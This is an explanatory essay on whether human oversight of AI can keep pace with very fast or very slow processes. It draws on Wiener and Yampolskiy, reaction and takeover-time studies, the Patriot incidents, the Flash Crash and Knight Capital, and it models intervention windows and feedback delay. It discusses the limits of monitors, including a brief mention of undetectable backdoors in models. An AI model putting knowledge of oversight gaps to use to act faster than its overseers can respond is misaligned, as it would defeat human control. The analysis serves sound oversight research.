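# Can human overseers keep up with very fast and very slow AI processes?

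## The question and its origins

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches an AI system, or checks its work, and steps in when something goes wrong. Regulators require it, and companies promise it and include messages in their AI products asking users to double-check the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list many such recommendations and warn that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. Timing is one reason it can fail. An AI system may finish something harmful before anyone can react, or it may do harm so gradually that nobody sees a moment when they should react.

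Both problems appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which Norbert Wiener adapted from a lecture for the journal *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He described a driver whose car hits a wall head-on before the driver can take in what he sees and stop. He also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

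Wiener treated the factory as another machine that outpaces its owner, though unlike the driver, who had no time to act, the owner had six months to flip a switch but didn't know he should.

The most useful idea in the article is that being able to stop a machine is different from knowing when to stop it. People control what they do through feedback. They act, see what happens and correct. Wiener compared an overseer without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, if a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until the damage is done.

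Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually understand every machine they build, but he worried that this understanding might come too late. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he concluded that human criticism of a machine may have no effect "until long after it is relevant".

He also wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster. His example of a slow process was science, for which 50 years are like a day in one person's life, so each scientist sees only a small stretch of it. Here the human is faster than the process, so speeding people up would not help.

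Wiener's essay was speculative and contained no measurements. Computers had only recently reached the factory floor. The historian Sungook Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September, arguing that a machine has no will and that whatever it seems to intend comes from its programmer (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). That may be right, but it doesn't solve the timing problem, because a bottle factory without a will can still fill a warehouse by following last year's instructions. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers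 had done in the meantime.

### Yampolskiy's premises

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Wiener and goes a good deal further. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. His arguments about time appear in a section on human supervisors and another on time itself, and they reduce to four premises:

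1. AI systems act faster than people react. A person's reaction to a sight or a sound is much slower than a computer's response, which can take a millisecond or less.
2. Some AI processes may outlast human attention, or human lives. Yampolskiy mentions systems that operate over hundreds of years.
3. Two agents that run at very different speeds cannot interact, so neither can usefully monitor the other.
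4. A narrow AI, meaning one that does a limited job, lacks the breadth to judge a general one.

If all four hold, people cannot do the monitoring themselves and cannot hand it to a simpler machine either.

Yampolskiy mostly asserts these premises and does not test them; he states that the paper "uses no data". The support he cites is uneven. For the speed premise he has Wiener's essay and a real empirical study, a 2013 paper by Neil Johnson and colleagues on machine activity faster than human response. Even so, whether speed defeats an overseer depends on how long the harm takes to become irreversible, and a machine's reaction time does not settle that. For the systems that run over hundreds of years he cites Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. That is a long-running study *of* AI, conducted by people, and no example of an AI process that lasts a century. (If anything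 it is mild evidence on the other side, since institutions can plan to keep watching for longer than any one person can.)

He cites nothing for the claim about narrow AI. Whether it holds probably depends on the fault, since a checker can recognise a payment to a forbidden account without understanding the whole system. He also cites nothing for the claim that agents of very different speeds cannot interact, which is too strong as worded. A laptop performs billions of operations in the second its user takes to press a key, yet the two can interact because the laptop waits for input. Wiener made a milder claim that is easier to defend, that human and machine "do not gear together without serious difficulties".

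There is also a mismatch between the premises and the conclusion. Yampolskiy defines monitorability as a kind of forecasting. Take an AI system *A*, a set *I* of states it can receive as input, and a set *U* of advanced capabilities it might show. Monitorability is then a mapping

M(A): I → P(U)

where P(U) is the set of all subsets of *U*. In words, for every possible input, the monitor must correctly name the combination of advanced capabilities that could appear. This is a very high bar. A driver who brakes for a wall has not forecast everything the car might do. He has seen the wall early enough. People might fail Yampolskiy's test completely and still stop most harmful actions in time.

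Some of the paper's other arguments bear more directly on forecasting but have little to do with time. These include a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on hidden backdoors in machine-learning models that no efficient test can detect. His heading calls monitoring "impossible", but his claims about time are more cautious. He writes that people "may not" keep up and that a narrow monitor "may fail". He also suggests partial remedies, including detailed logs and AI systems that check one another. The four premises are therefore best read as hypotheses, each of which could be true of some systems and false of others.

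### The pace of events as a whole

A broader version of the argument concerns the pace of change across society rather than a single overseer. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) argues that AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. "X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-run future. People need time to make choices that are better than random, and faster change leaves them less of it, so human choice might eventually play almost no part in what happens. If people no longer choose the future, it will probably be bad by their own standards. A shorter version by the same writers, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, compares this to Tetris, which speeds up until the player's moves get worse and the player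 loses.

"Speed" can mean several things. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, which is roughly Yampolskiy's point. But developers may also produce new AI systems unusually fast, those systems may help invent other technologies, such as weapons, just as fast, and society may change faster in response. A government could have perfect control over every individual AI system and still fail to keep up with the other changes.

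Grace, Young and Hart list objections to their own argument. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. Deliberate steering may matter less to the survival of civilisations than people like to think. The argument would also justify alarm about many technologies, and a prediction as extreme as human extinction needs strong evidence.

The most important objection for oversight is that AI also speeds up detection and response. Unlike the Tetris player, who has the same hands and eyes at every level, a human overseer can get better tools, including AI tools, so the pace at which people can take part is not fixed.

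In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the danger comes from uneven acceleration. If every process in history sped up equally, only the dates would change, but speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing down everything else. They ask readers to imagine the past century with all of its technological change, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They expect that AI advisers could help significantly, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions down. In one of their examples, a key advisory meeting on US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

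This is a thought experiment plus an anecdote, so it cannot establish how large the lag would be, but it helps identify which steps cause it. Even if an AI tool spots a problem in a second, the notice period for the meeting is still 15 days. The objection is strong where machines can take over the slow step, but weak where that step is a person making up their mind or a procedure that exists to give people time.

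### The vocabulary, with a grocery order

Suppose a family hands its grocery shopping to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. Here, the agent searches a shop's website, fills a basket and pays.

The family could let the agent fill the basket but require a parent's approval before it pays. This arrangement has a **human in the loop**, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. Or the agent could pay by itself and notify the parent, who could still cancel. This arrangement has a **human on the loop**, meaning that the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. US defence policy makes much the same distinction for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" with weapons whose operators can monitor an attack and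 halt it.

In everyday usage, people often say "in the loop" more loosely, about anyone who supervises a system, including someone who only gets the notifications. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen complain in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) that policymakers have used "on the loop" to move people further away from the systems they oversee. If the parent is slow to respond, dinner is late when the parent is in the loop, whereas the order goes through when the parent is only on the loop.

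Now suppose the agent pays by itself, and at 6:00 it orders forty litres of milk when the family wanted four. The parent gets a notification at once. The shop packs the order at 7:00, and after that nobody can cancel it. That hour is the **intervention window**, the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment when the harm can no longer be prevented. The parent looks at the phone at 6:40, takes two minutes to work out what has happened and another minute to find the cancel button. Those 43 minutes are the **response time**, the time from the first visible sign to an effective correction, including noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. The oversight works because the response time is shorter than the intervention window. If the shop had packed the order at 6:30, the same response would have come too late.

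**Reaction time** is much narrower: the time from a signal to the start of a simple, prepared response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. It takes up a fraction of a second of those 43 minutes. Yampolskiy's comparison of human reaction times with computer speeds therefore includes only the smallest part of the human side and omits the window.

Leins and Kaspersen make a similar mistake with a more serious case. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. They write that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. This compares the time a person had to intervene with the time a computer takes to reach a decision. Even when a computer decides in milliseconds, an overseer has plenty of time to intervene if the decision takes half an hour to do any damage, but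 none if the damage is immediate.

### Speed, volume and slowness

The family's arrangement can break down in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

*Speed* is the case where the intervention window is too short. If the shop packs within five seconds of payment, a parent on the loop can only watch. To intervene, the parent must be able to respond within the window. A louder alert could shorten the response time, or the shop could lengthen the window by holding orders for an hour.

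With *volume*, there might be plenty of time to check any one order, but there are too many orders. Suppose the agent hunts for bargains and places 300 small orders a day. At half a minute each, checking them all takes two and a half hours. The limit is now **review capacity**, the number of actions a person or team can examine properly in a given time. Going back to having the parent approve every order would solve the speed problem but make this one worse, since every order would have to wait for approval and a tired parent would soon be approving without reading.

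The bottle factory's problem is *slowness*. If the agent places one order a week and slightly favours more expensive brands, so that the bill rises by one per cent each time, the family will be paying about two-thirds more for its food after a year. This is **drift**, a gradual change with no single step large enough to stand out. The parent would have time to read every order and might well approve all 52, because each one would look like the order from the week before.

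## How quickly a person can respond

Researchers have measured most stages of an overseer's response time, though rarely in the same experiment. The measured stages take anywhere from under a quarter of a second to several hours.

### Reacting and choosing

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, aged 18 to 65. Participants pressed a mouse button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a monitor. They did 20 practice trials and then 120 real ones, with a new target every 1 to 1.8 seconds. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, about 18 of which came from delays in the monitor and the mouse. A second laboratory ran nearly the same test on 189 people in California and measured an average of 238 milliseconds. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age.

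These figures are the minimum response times for any overseer. The participants knew exactly what the signal would look like and that it would arrive within two seconds. They had one possible response and a finger already on the button, and a mistake had no consequences for them. Even so, they missed about 3 per cent of the targets.

If there are several possible signals, each with its own button, people slow down in a regular way. W. E. Hick, in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), and Ray Hyman, in *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time* (1953), found that the time grows with the amount of information in the signal. For *n* equally likely signals, one common form of the Hick-Hyman law is

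T = a + b log₂ n

Here *T* is the average reaction time, *a* is the time for everything except choosing (mostly seeing and moving), and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the number of signals. Log₂ *n* is the information in the signal, in bits.

If *a* is 0.23 seconds, roughly the figure from Woods and colleagues, and we assume *b* is 0.15 seconds, then *T* for one signal is 0.23 seconds, because log₂ 1 is zero. For an operator with eight alarms and eight matching buttons, log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so *T* = 0.23 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.68 seconds. Going from eight alarms to sixteen adds only 0.15 seconds.

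When some signals are more likely than others, *H* = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ replaces log₂ *n* as the measure of information, where pᵢ is the probability of signal *i*. If one of the eight signals means "all normal" and appears 90 per cent of the time, while the other seven share the remainder equally, *H* is about 0.75 bits and the average response time falls to 0.34 seconds. But that average mostly reflects the routine signal, and people respond more slowly to the rare signals that an overseer is there to catch.

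Choosing is this quick only because somebody has already worked out which button goes with which alarm.

### Taking over from automation

Much of the best evidence on the next stage comes from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, about twelve times the simple reaction time.

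Average takeover times in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some people were in more of a hurry than others. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. In direct comparisons, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a long deadline than when they had a short one. Takeover time therefore partly reflects motivation, which may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

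Drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer to respond if they had been holding a phone or tablet, because they had to put it down and get both hands on the wheel.

For safety, the slowest responses matter more than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some drivers typically take much longer than the rest to take over. In simulator tests without any emergency, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). The pooled average is also probably too low, because it leaves out the drivers who never responded.

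Nearly all of these studies used simulators. There is some evidence that people are quicker in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. This figure is hard to interpret because those drivers may well have been professional testers who were expecting trouble.

Takeover time also ends when the driver first acts, whereas response time, as defined earlier, runs until the correction works. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took more than 21 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

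Drivers also need time to understand what is around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants rebuilt the scene from above, placing the other cars and marking which were faster or slower than their own. Their errors about position stopped shrinking at clip lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors about speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds. So a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may know roughly where the nearest cars are but have little idea which are closing in.

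Two simulator studies also suggest that drivers need time to readjust when they take over from automation. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

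Regulators have had to turn findings like these into time limits. *UN Regulation No. 157 (United Nations, 2023)* covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, it begins a controlled stop at least 10 seconds after the demand started. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

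Ten seconds is much longer than the 2.72-second average. It is about as long as Lu's participants needed to work out where the surrounding cars were, but much less than Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's tests took longer than that to respond. The regulation therefore doesn't rely on the driver. It requires the car to be able to stop by itself, and to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and alert.

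The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend giving drivers anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds of warning before they must take over, and several suggest that the common choice of 7 is too short. However, a driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

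### Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault

A driver knows that the alert means to take the wheel, but a new kind of alert has no prepared response. Someone must check that it is real, find which part of the system is at fault and make sure that the remedy will not do more damage. The Hick-Hyman law does not apply, because there is no list of *n* options to choose from.

Companies that run large internet services sometimes publish detailed timelines of this work. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by chief executive Matthew Prince, describes a major failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. An automatic test caught the problem at 11:31, and engineers were investigating a minute later. They suspected an attack because the errors came and went and the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. The real cause was a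 change to database permissions, which had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's machines regularly load. A workaround reduced the damage at 13:05, and the engineers stopped the bad file from spreading at 14:24, almost three hours after they started investigating.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, had a large outage a month earlier. According to the company's own summary, errors began at 11:48 in the evening. Engineers traced them to faulty address records for a database service within 50 minutes, and restored the records within another 107 minutes.

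These two outages are famous, so they probably overstate how long an ordinary fault takes to handle. Still, both companies had specialists on call and better monitoring than most organisations. Neither failure required anyone to work out what an AI system was trying to do, which could add a step.

### Getting permission, and the Patriot batteries

In an organisation, the person who understands a problem is often not the person who can fix it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that an overseer must be able both to see that something is wrong and to do something about it. They describe oversight spread over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct one faulty AI-generated report on the spot. If the system has been getting worse across thousands of scans, the radiologist may see only a few of them, and a developer has to retrain the system.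 A compliance officer may have to order the retraining first.

Their framework contains no timings, but it suggests why organisations are slower than individuals. At each handover, another person has to notice and understand a message, and may want to check it before acting. If people disagree about what is happening, they have to settle that too. Some of this delay is justified, because an organisation that lets anyone stop anything will often stop things by mistake.

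The US Army's Patriot air-defence system uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the sky, and it can launch missiles at them. The crew can be "in the loop", where they must approve each launch, or "on the loop" in automatic mode, where they can only veto one. In automatic mode, they may have just seconds to veto a launch against an incoming ballistic missile.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The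 Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

A minute is some 260 times the simple reaction time, so the crew's reflexes did not cause the loss of the Tornado. To save the aircraft, they would have had to doubt the symbol on their screen and find independent evidence against it. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. According to the summary, their training had also concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But they believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

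Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the enemy fired few missiles and there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

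### Which stages can training and better displays shorten?

The table compares the stages. The stages overlap in practice and the figures come from very different tasks, so adding the figures up would be a mistake.

| Stage | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | 0.23 to 0.24 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| Choice among eight practised responses | about 0.7 seconds | Hick-Hyman law, worked example |
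| First action when taking over a car | 2.7 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Understanding the traffic | 7 to 12 seconds for positions, 20 or more for speeds | Lu and colleagues |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |
| Diagnosing and fixing an unfamiliar fault | two and a half to three hours | Amazon and Cloudflare outages |
| Getting permission | nothing if agreed in advance, otherwise up to weeks | the 15 days' notice for a US vaccine meeting |

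These times are for ordinary people using ordinary equipment. Training and better displays would shorten some stages of the response.

Practice hardly improves simple reaction time. In a follow-up study, *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 48 people three times at weekly intervals and found no significant learning, with averages of 231.5, 231.7 and 228.9 milliseconds. Choice reaction time can be reduced much more, because practice lowers *b* and a designer can lower *n* by replacing eight buttons with one that stops everything.

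Takeover times also improve. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alert they could hear or feel than to a purely visual one. These are large gains compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but that average already includes some of them, because most of the studies tested each driver repeatedly. A driver who has to take over for the first time in a year may be slower. Zhang and colleagues doubt that new kinds of alert will achieve much more, and would prefer longer-range sensors that give drivers more time.

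Drivers who start responding sooner don't necessarily regain control sooner. Merat's team compared handovers that came at a fixed time with handovers that came whenever the driver had looked away for too long. After about ten seconds, drivers steered better if the handover had come at a fixed time, but they took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both cases. Under time pressure, some drivers respond quickly but brake or steer harshly.

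A display might help more with understanding. Lu's participants had to judge speeds from the road view and three mirrors. A screen that showed every nearby car's speed could presumably save them some of those 20 seconds, though the experiment did not test one. But the display has to be accurate. The Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed a clear symbol for an incoming missile, and a clearer symbol would only have helped them make the mistake of firing sooner.

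Training speeds up the diagnosis of faults that somebody has seen before. Engineers can write down the remedy and rehearse it, so they only have to choose among known responses. For a new fault, general practice at investigating and better records help, but engineers still have to form a theory and test it. John Hawley, a psychologist who spent years studying Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had relied too much on routine drills, when crews needed the expertise to judge the automation's output. Such expertise takes a long time to build.

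An organisation can remove most of the delay in getting permission by deciding beforehand who may stop the system and on what grounds. A hospital, for example, could let the radiologist on duty switch off a faulty AI tool without asking anyone.

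## How long there is to stop a fast process

Whether a response time is short enough depends on how soon the harm becomes final. If the first sign of trouble becomes visible at time t₁, and t₂ is the last moment when a correction could still prevent the harm, the intervention window is

W = t₂ − t₁

The overseer can prevent the harm only if the response time *R* is shorter:

R < W

Both clocks start when the sign appears, whether or not anybody sees it. If an alert sits unread for an hour, the overseer loses an hour of the window. If the first visible sign is the harm itself, *W* is zero and no overseer can prevent it.

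Many failures do harm gradually, and overseers have longer to prevent the later harm than the earlier harm. Suppose a faulty trading program loses money every second. Nobody may have time to prevent the first loss, but the managers might have an hour before the losses bankrupt the firm. A response too slow to prevent the first loss could still prevent bankruptcy, so anyone estimating the time available has to specify which harm they mean.

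### Speed and reversibility

The condition R < W does not include the machine's speed, which is a problem for Yampolskiy's premise that agents running at very different speeds cannot usefully monitor each other.

A program that goes through 100,000 family photos in a minute and deletes the ones that look like duplicates makes more than 1,600 decisions a second. But if the deleted photos stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the owner can take a week to notice that the wedding pictures are missing and still get them back.

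Suppose an AI agent that writes emails no faster than a human typist spends an hour on a message, then sends a confidential client list to the wrong company. Nobody can unsend the email, so an owner who sees only sent messages has no time to stop it. If the owner can watch the draft, the wrong address might be on the screen for several minutes before the message goes out, which gives an attentive owner plenty of time to step in.

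The fast program is easy to supervise and the slow one may not be, so a speed difference alone can't make oversight impossible. How early people can see the effects and whether they can undo them matter more. People can undo a change only if somebody kept the old version and nobody has relied on the new one. A bank can reverse a mistaken transfer on its books, but it may never recover the money if the recipient has spent it.

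Speed still matters because, when a harm takes many steps, a faster machine finishes them sooner and leaves less time to stop it. Even when overseers have a long time to step in, a fast machine can take thousands of actions in that time, which makes the bad ones harder to find.

### Faults that grow

Some faults feed on themselves. A computer virus copies itself, and the copies make more copies. A falling price can set off automatic sales, which push the price down further. In the simplest model, the fault grows in proportion to its size:

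x(t) = x₀ · e^(at)

Here *x* is the size of the fault, x₀ is its size at the start and *a* is its growth rate. The fault doubles in a time D = ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a. If people can first see the fault at size *s*, and the harm becomes irreversible at size *X*, the window is

W = D · log₂(X/s)

If the loss from a fault doubles every minute, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large after ten minutes. A company that can spot the fault once it has cost $1,000, and cannot survive a loss of $1 million, therefore has about ten minutes to stop it.

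Spotting the fault when losses reach $500 would give the company only one extra minute, while slowing the fault so that it doubles every two minutes would add ten. Responding faster also greatly reduces the loss. A company that shuts the system down after five minutes has lost about $32,000, compared with about $1 million after ten.

This assumes that the overseer has an off switch and is willing to use it. Often the system has to keep running, and the overseer has to push the fault back down in the meantime. An operator might delete false entries from a database while a program goes on adding them. Control engineers describe this situation with a delayed feedback equation:

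dx/dt = a·x(t) − K·x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the fault changes. The first term on the right is the fault's own growth. The second is the correction, where *K* is its strength and *τ* (tau) is the delay between the fault reaching a certain size and a correction for that size taking effect. The correction is proportional, so the overseer applies twice as much of it to a fault that looks twice as large.

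With no delay, any *K* greater than *a* makes the fault shrink. With a delay, every correction fits the fault as it was a time *τ* ago. To find out how much delay the overseer can afford, look at the borderline case in which the fault neither dies out nor grows but swings up and down forever, at some rate *ω* (omega). Putting x(t) = e^(iωt) into the equation gives two conditions:

a = K · cos(ωτ)

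ω = K · sin(ωτ)

Divide the second by the first and write θ for ωτ. The result is

tan θ / θ = 1/(aτ)

For any angle θ between zero and a right angle, tan θ is larger than θ, so the left side is greater than 1 and the equation has a solution in that range only if aτ < 1. In that case, the fault dies out for every *K* between *a* and a/cos θ. If aτ is 1 or more, no value of *K* works, because any correction strong enough to keep up with the growth overshoots.

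Since a = 0.69/D, the condition aτ < 1 means the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, which is 87 seconds for the fault that doubles every minute.

In practice, the overseer's delay needs to be well below this limit. If the delay is 30 seconds, any correction strength between 1 and 3.9 times *a* will work. At 60 seconds, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.67 times *a*. At 84 seconds, it is only 1 to 1.05 times *a*, so the overseer would need to know the growth rate of a new fault to within 5 per cent, which few people do.

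Under this limit, a driver who acts 2.7 seconds after an alert could in principle keep a fault that doubles every two seconds under control. Amazon's engineers needed about two and a half hours to find and repair faulty address records. With that delay, proportional correction could control only a fault that took more than 104 minutes to double.

Real faults rarely follow the equation for long, because they run out of things to damage, the delay varies, and people do not correct in proportion to what they see. The model is best for rough comparisons. For example, if the response takes ten doubling times, a slightly quicker overseer won't help.

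### Overshooting and forecasting

Delay can also turn a correction into a new fault. Suppose a firm has bought 100 shares by mistake. Every minute, a clerk reads a report that is one minute old and trades to cancel the excess or shortage it shows. The first report shows an excess of 100, so the clerk sells 100, which corrects the mistake. But the next report still shows 100, because it describes the position before the sale, so the clerk sells another 100. Now the firm is 100 shares short. The next report shows zero and the clerk does nothing, but the two after that show the shortage, and the clerk buys 100 shares each time. The firm then has 100 too many again, and the cycle repeats every six minutes.

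The clerk's arithmetic is right every time, but the corrections are too strong for information that old. If the clerk sold only half of what each report showed, the swings would shrink and die out.

The equation shows the same pattern when *a* is zero, meaning the fault does not grow by itself. If Kτ is below about 0.37, the fault shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings back and forth but settles down. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last, so the overseer's corrections make a stable problem worse. A slow overseer should therefore correct gently, but a fast-growing fault needs strong correction. Once aτ reaches 1, no correction is both gentle enough and strong enough.

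A forecast can relax this limit. If the clerk remembers having just sold 100 shares, the old report is no longer misleading, because the clerk can work out that the excess is now zero. In the general case, the overseer can estimate the current size of the fault from the last known size and the corrections made since then:

x(t) = e^(aτ) · x(t − τ) − ∫ e^(a(t−s)) · u(s) ds

Here u(s) is the correction made at time *s*, and the integral runs from t − τ to t. If the overseer bases the correction on this estimate instead of the old measurement, and the estimate is exact, then any *K* greater than *a* works and there is no limit on the delay.

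Even a crude forecast, based on the fault's size and how fast it is changing, lets an overseer tolerate a delay of up to 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. This limit follows from a result by Guillermo Silva, Aniruddha Datta and S. P. Bhattacharyya in *New Results on the Synthesis of PID Controllers* (2002).

Forecasts of a fault's size get worse quickly as the delay grows. Suppose the overseer underestimates the growth rate by 10 per cent. If the delay is half a doubling time, the estimate is only about 3 per cent too low. If the delay is ten doubling times, the overseer expects 512-fold growth when the fault has grown 1,024-fold, so the estimate is half the true size. Forecasts also can't cover a fault that began too recently to appear in the data. With a ten-minute delay, a new fault that doubles every minute will have grown about a thousandfold before the first correction.

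### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

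Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent. It fell 1.7 per cent in the last 15 seconds alone. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Anyone with a price screen could see the fall almost immediately, but people needed the rest of the four and a half minutes to understand it. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day, so a trader could not easily tell whether a malfunction or bad news was driving prices down. In the last 15 seconds, even a trader who already understood the fall would have had time to do little more than press a prepared button.

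Five seconds is also too short for people to diagnose anything. According to the regulators, some of the selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers came back. The pause therefore seems to have worked by interrupting the feedback between the programs, without any human judgement.

In the market for individual shares, pausing to check made the price falls worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after sudden price moves so that staff could find out what was happening. When enough firms paused, hardly any buyers were left, and some shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges had hours to reverse these trades, and they cancelled them. They let trades at smaller price moves stand, so an investor who had sold at a 50 per cent loss got nothing back.

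People still argue about what caused the crash, but that dispute does not change the timings. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, updated its order-routing software in late July 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, a disused function on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million.

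Forty-five minutes is a short time to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, even if it seems long compared with the Flash Crash. Cloudflare's engineers took almost three hours. Knight's staff had to work on a live system without written procedures for such an emergency. They made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

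The window had opened at about 8:01, 89 minutes before the first bad trade, when Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that named an error in the router. By the definition above, these emails were the first visible sign. The systems sent 97 of them before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight failed to notice the problem during those 89 minutes, then spent the next 45 diagnosing it.

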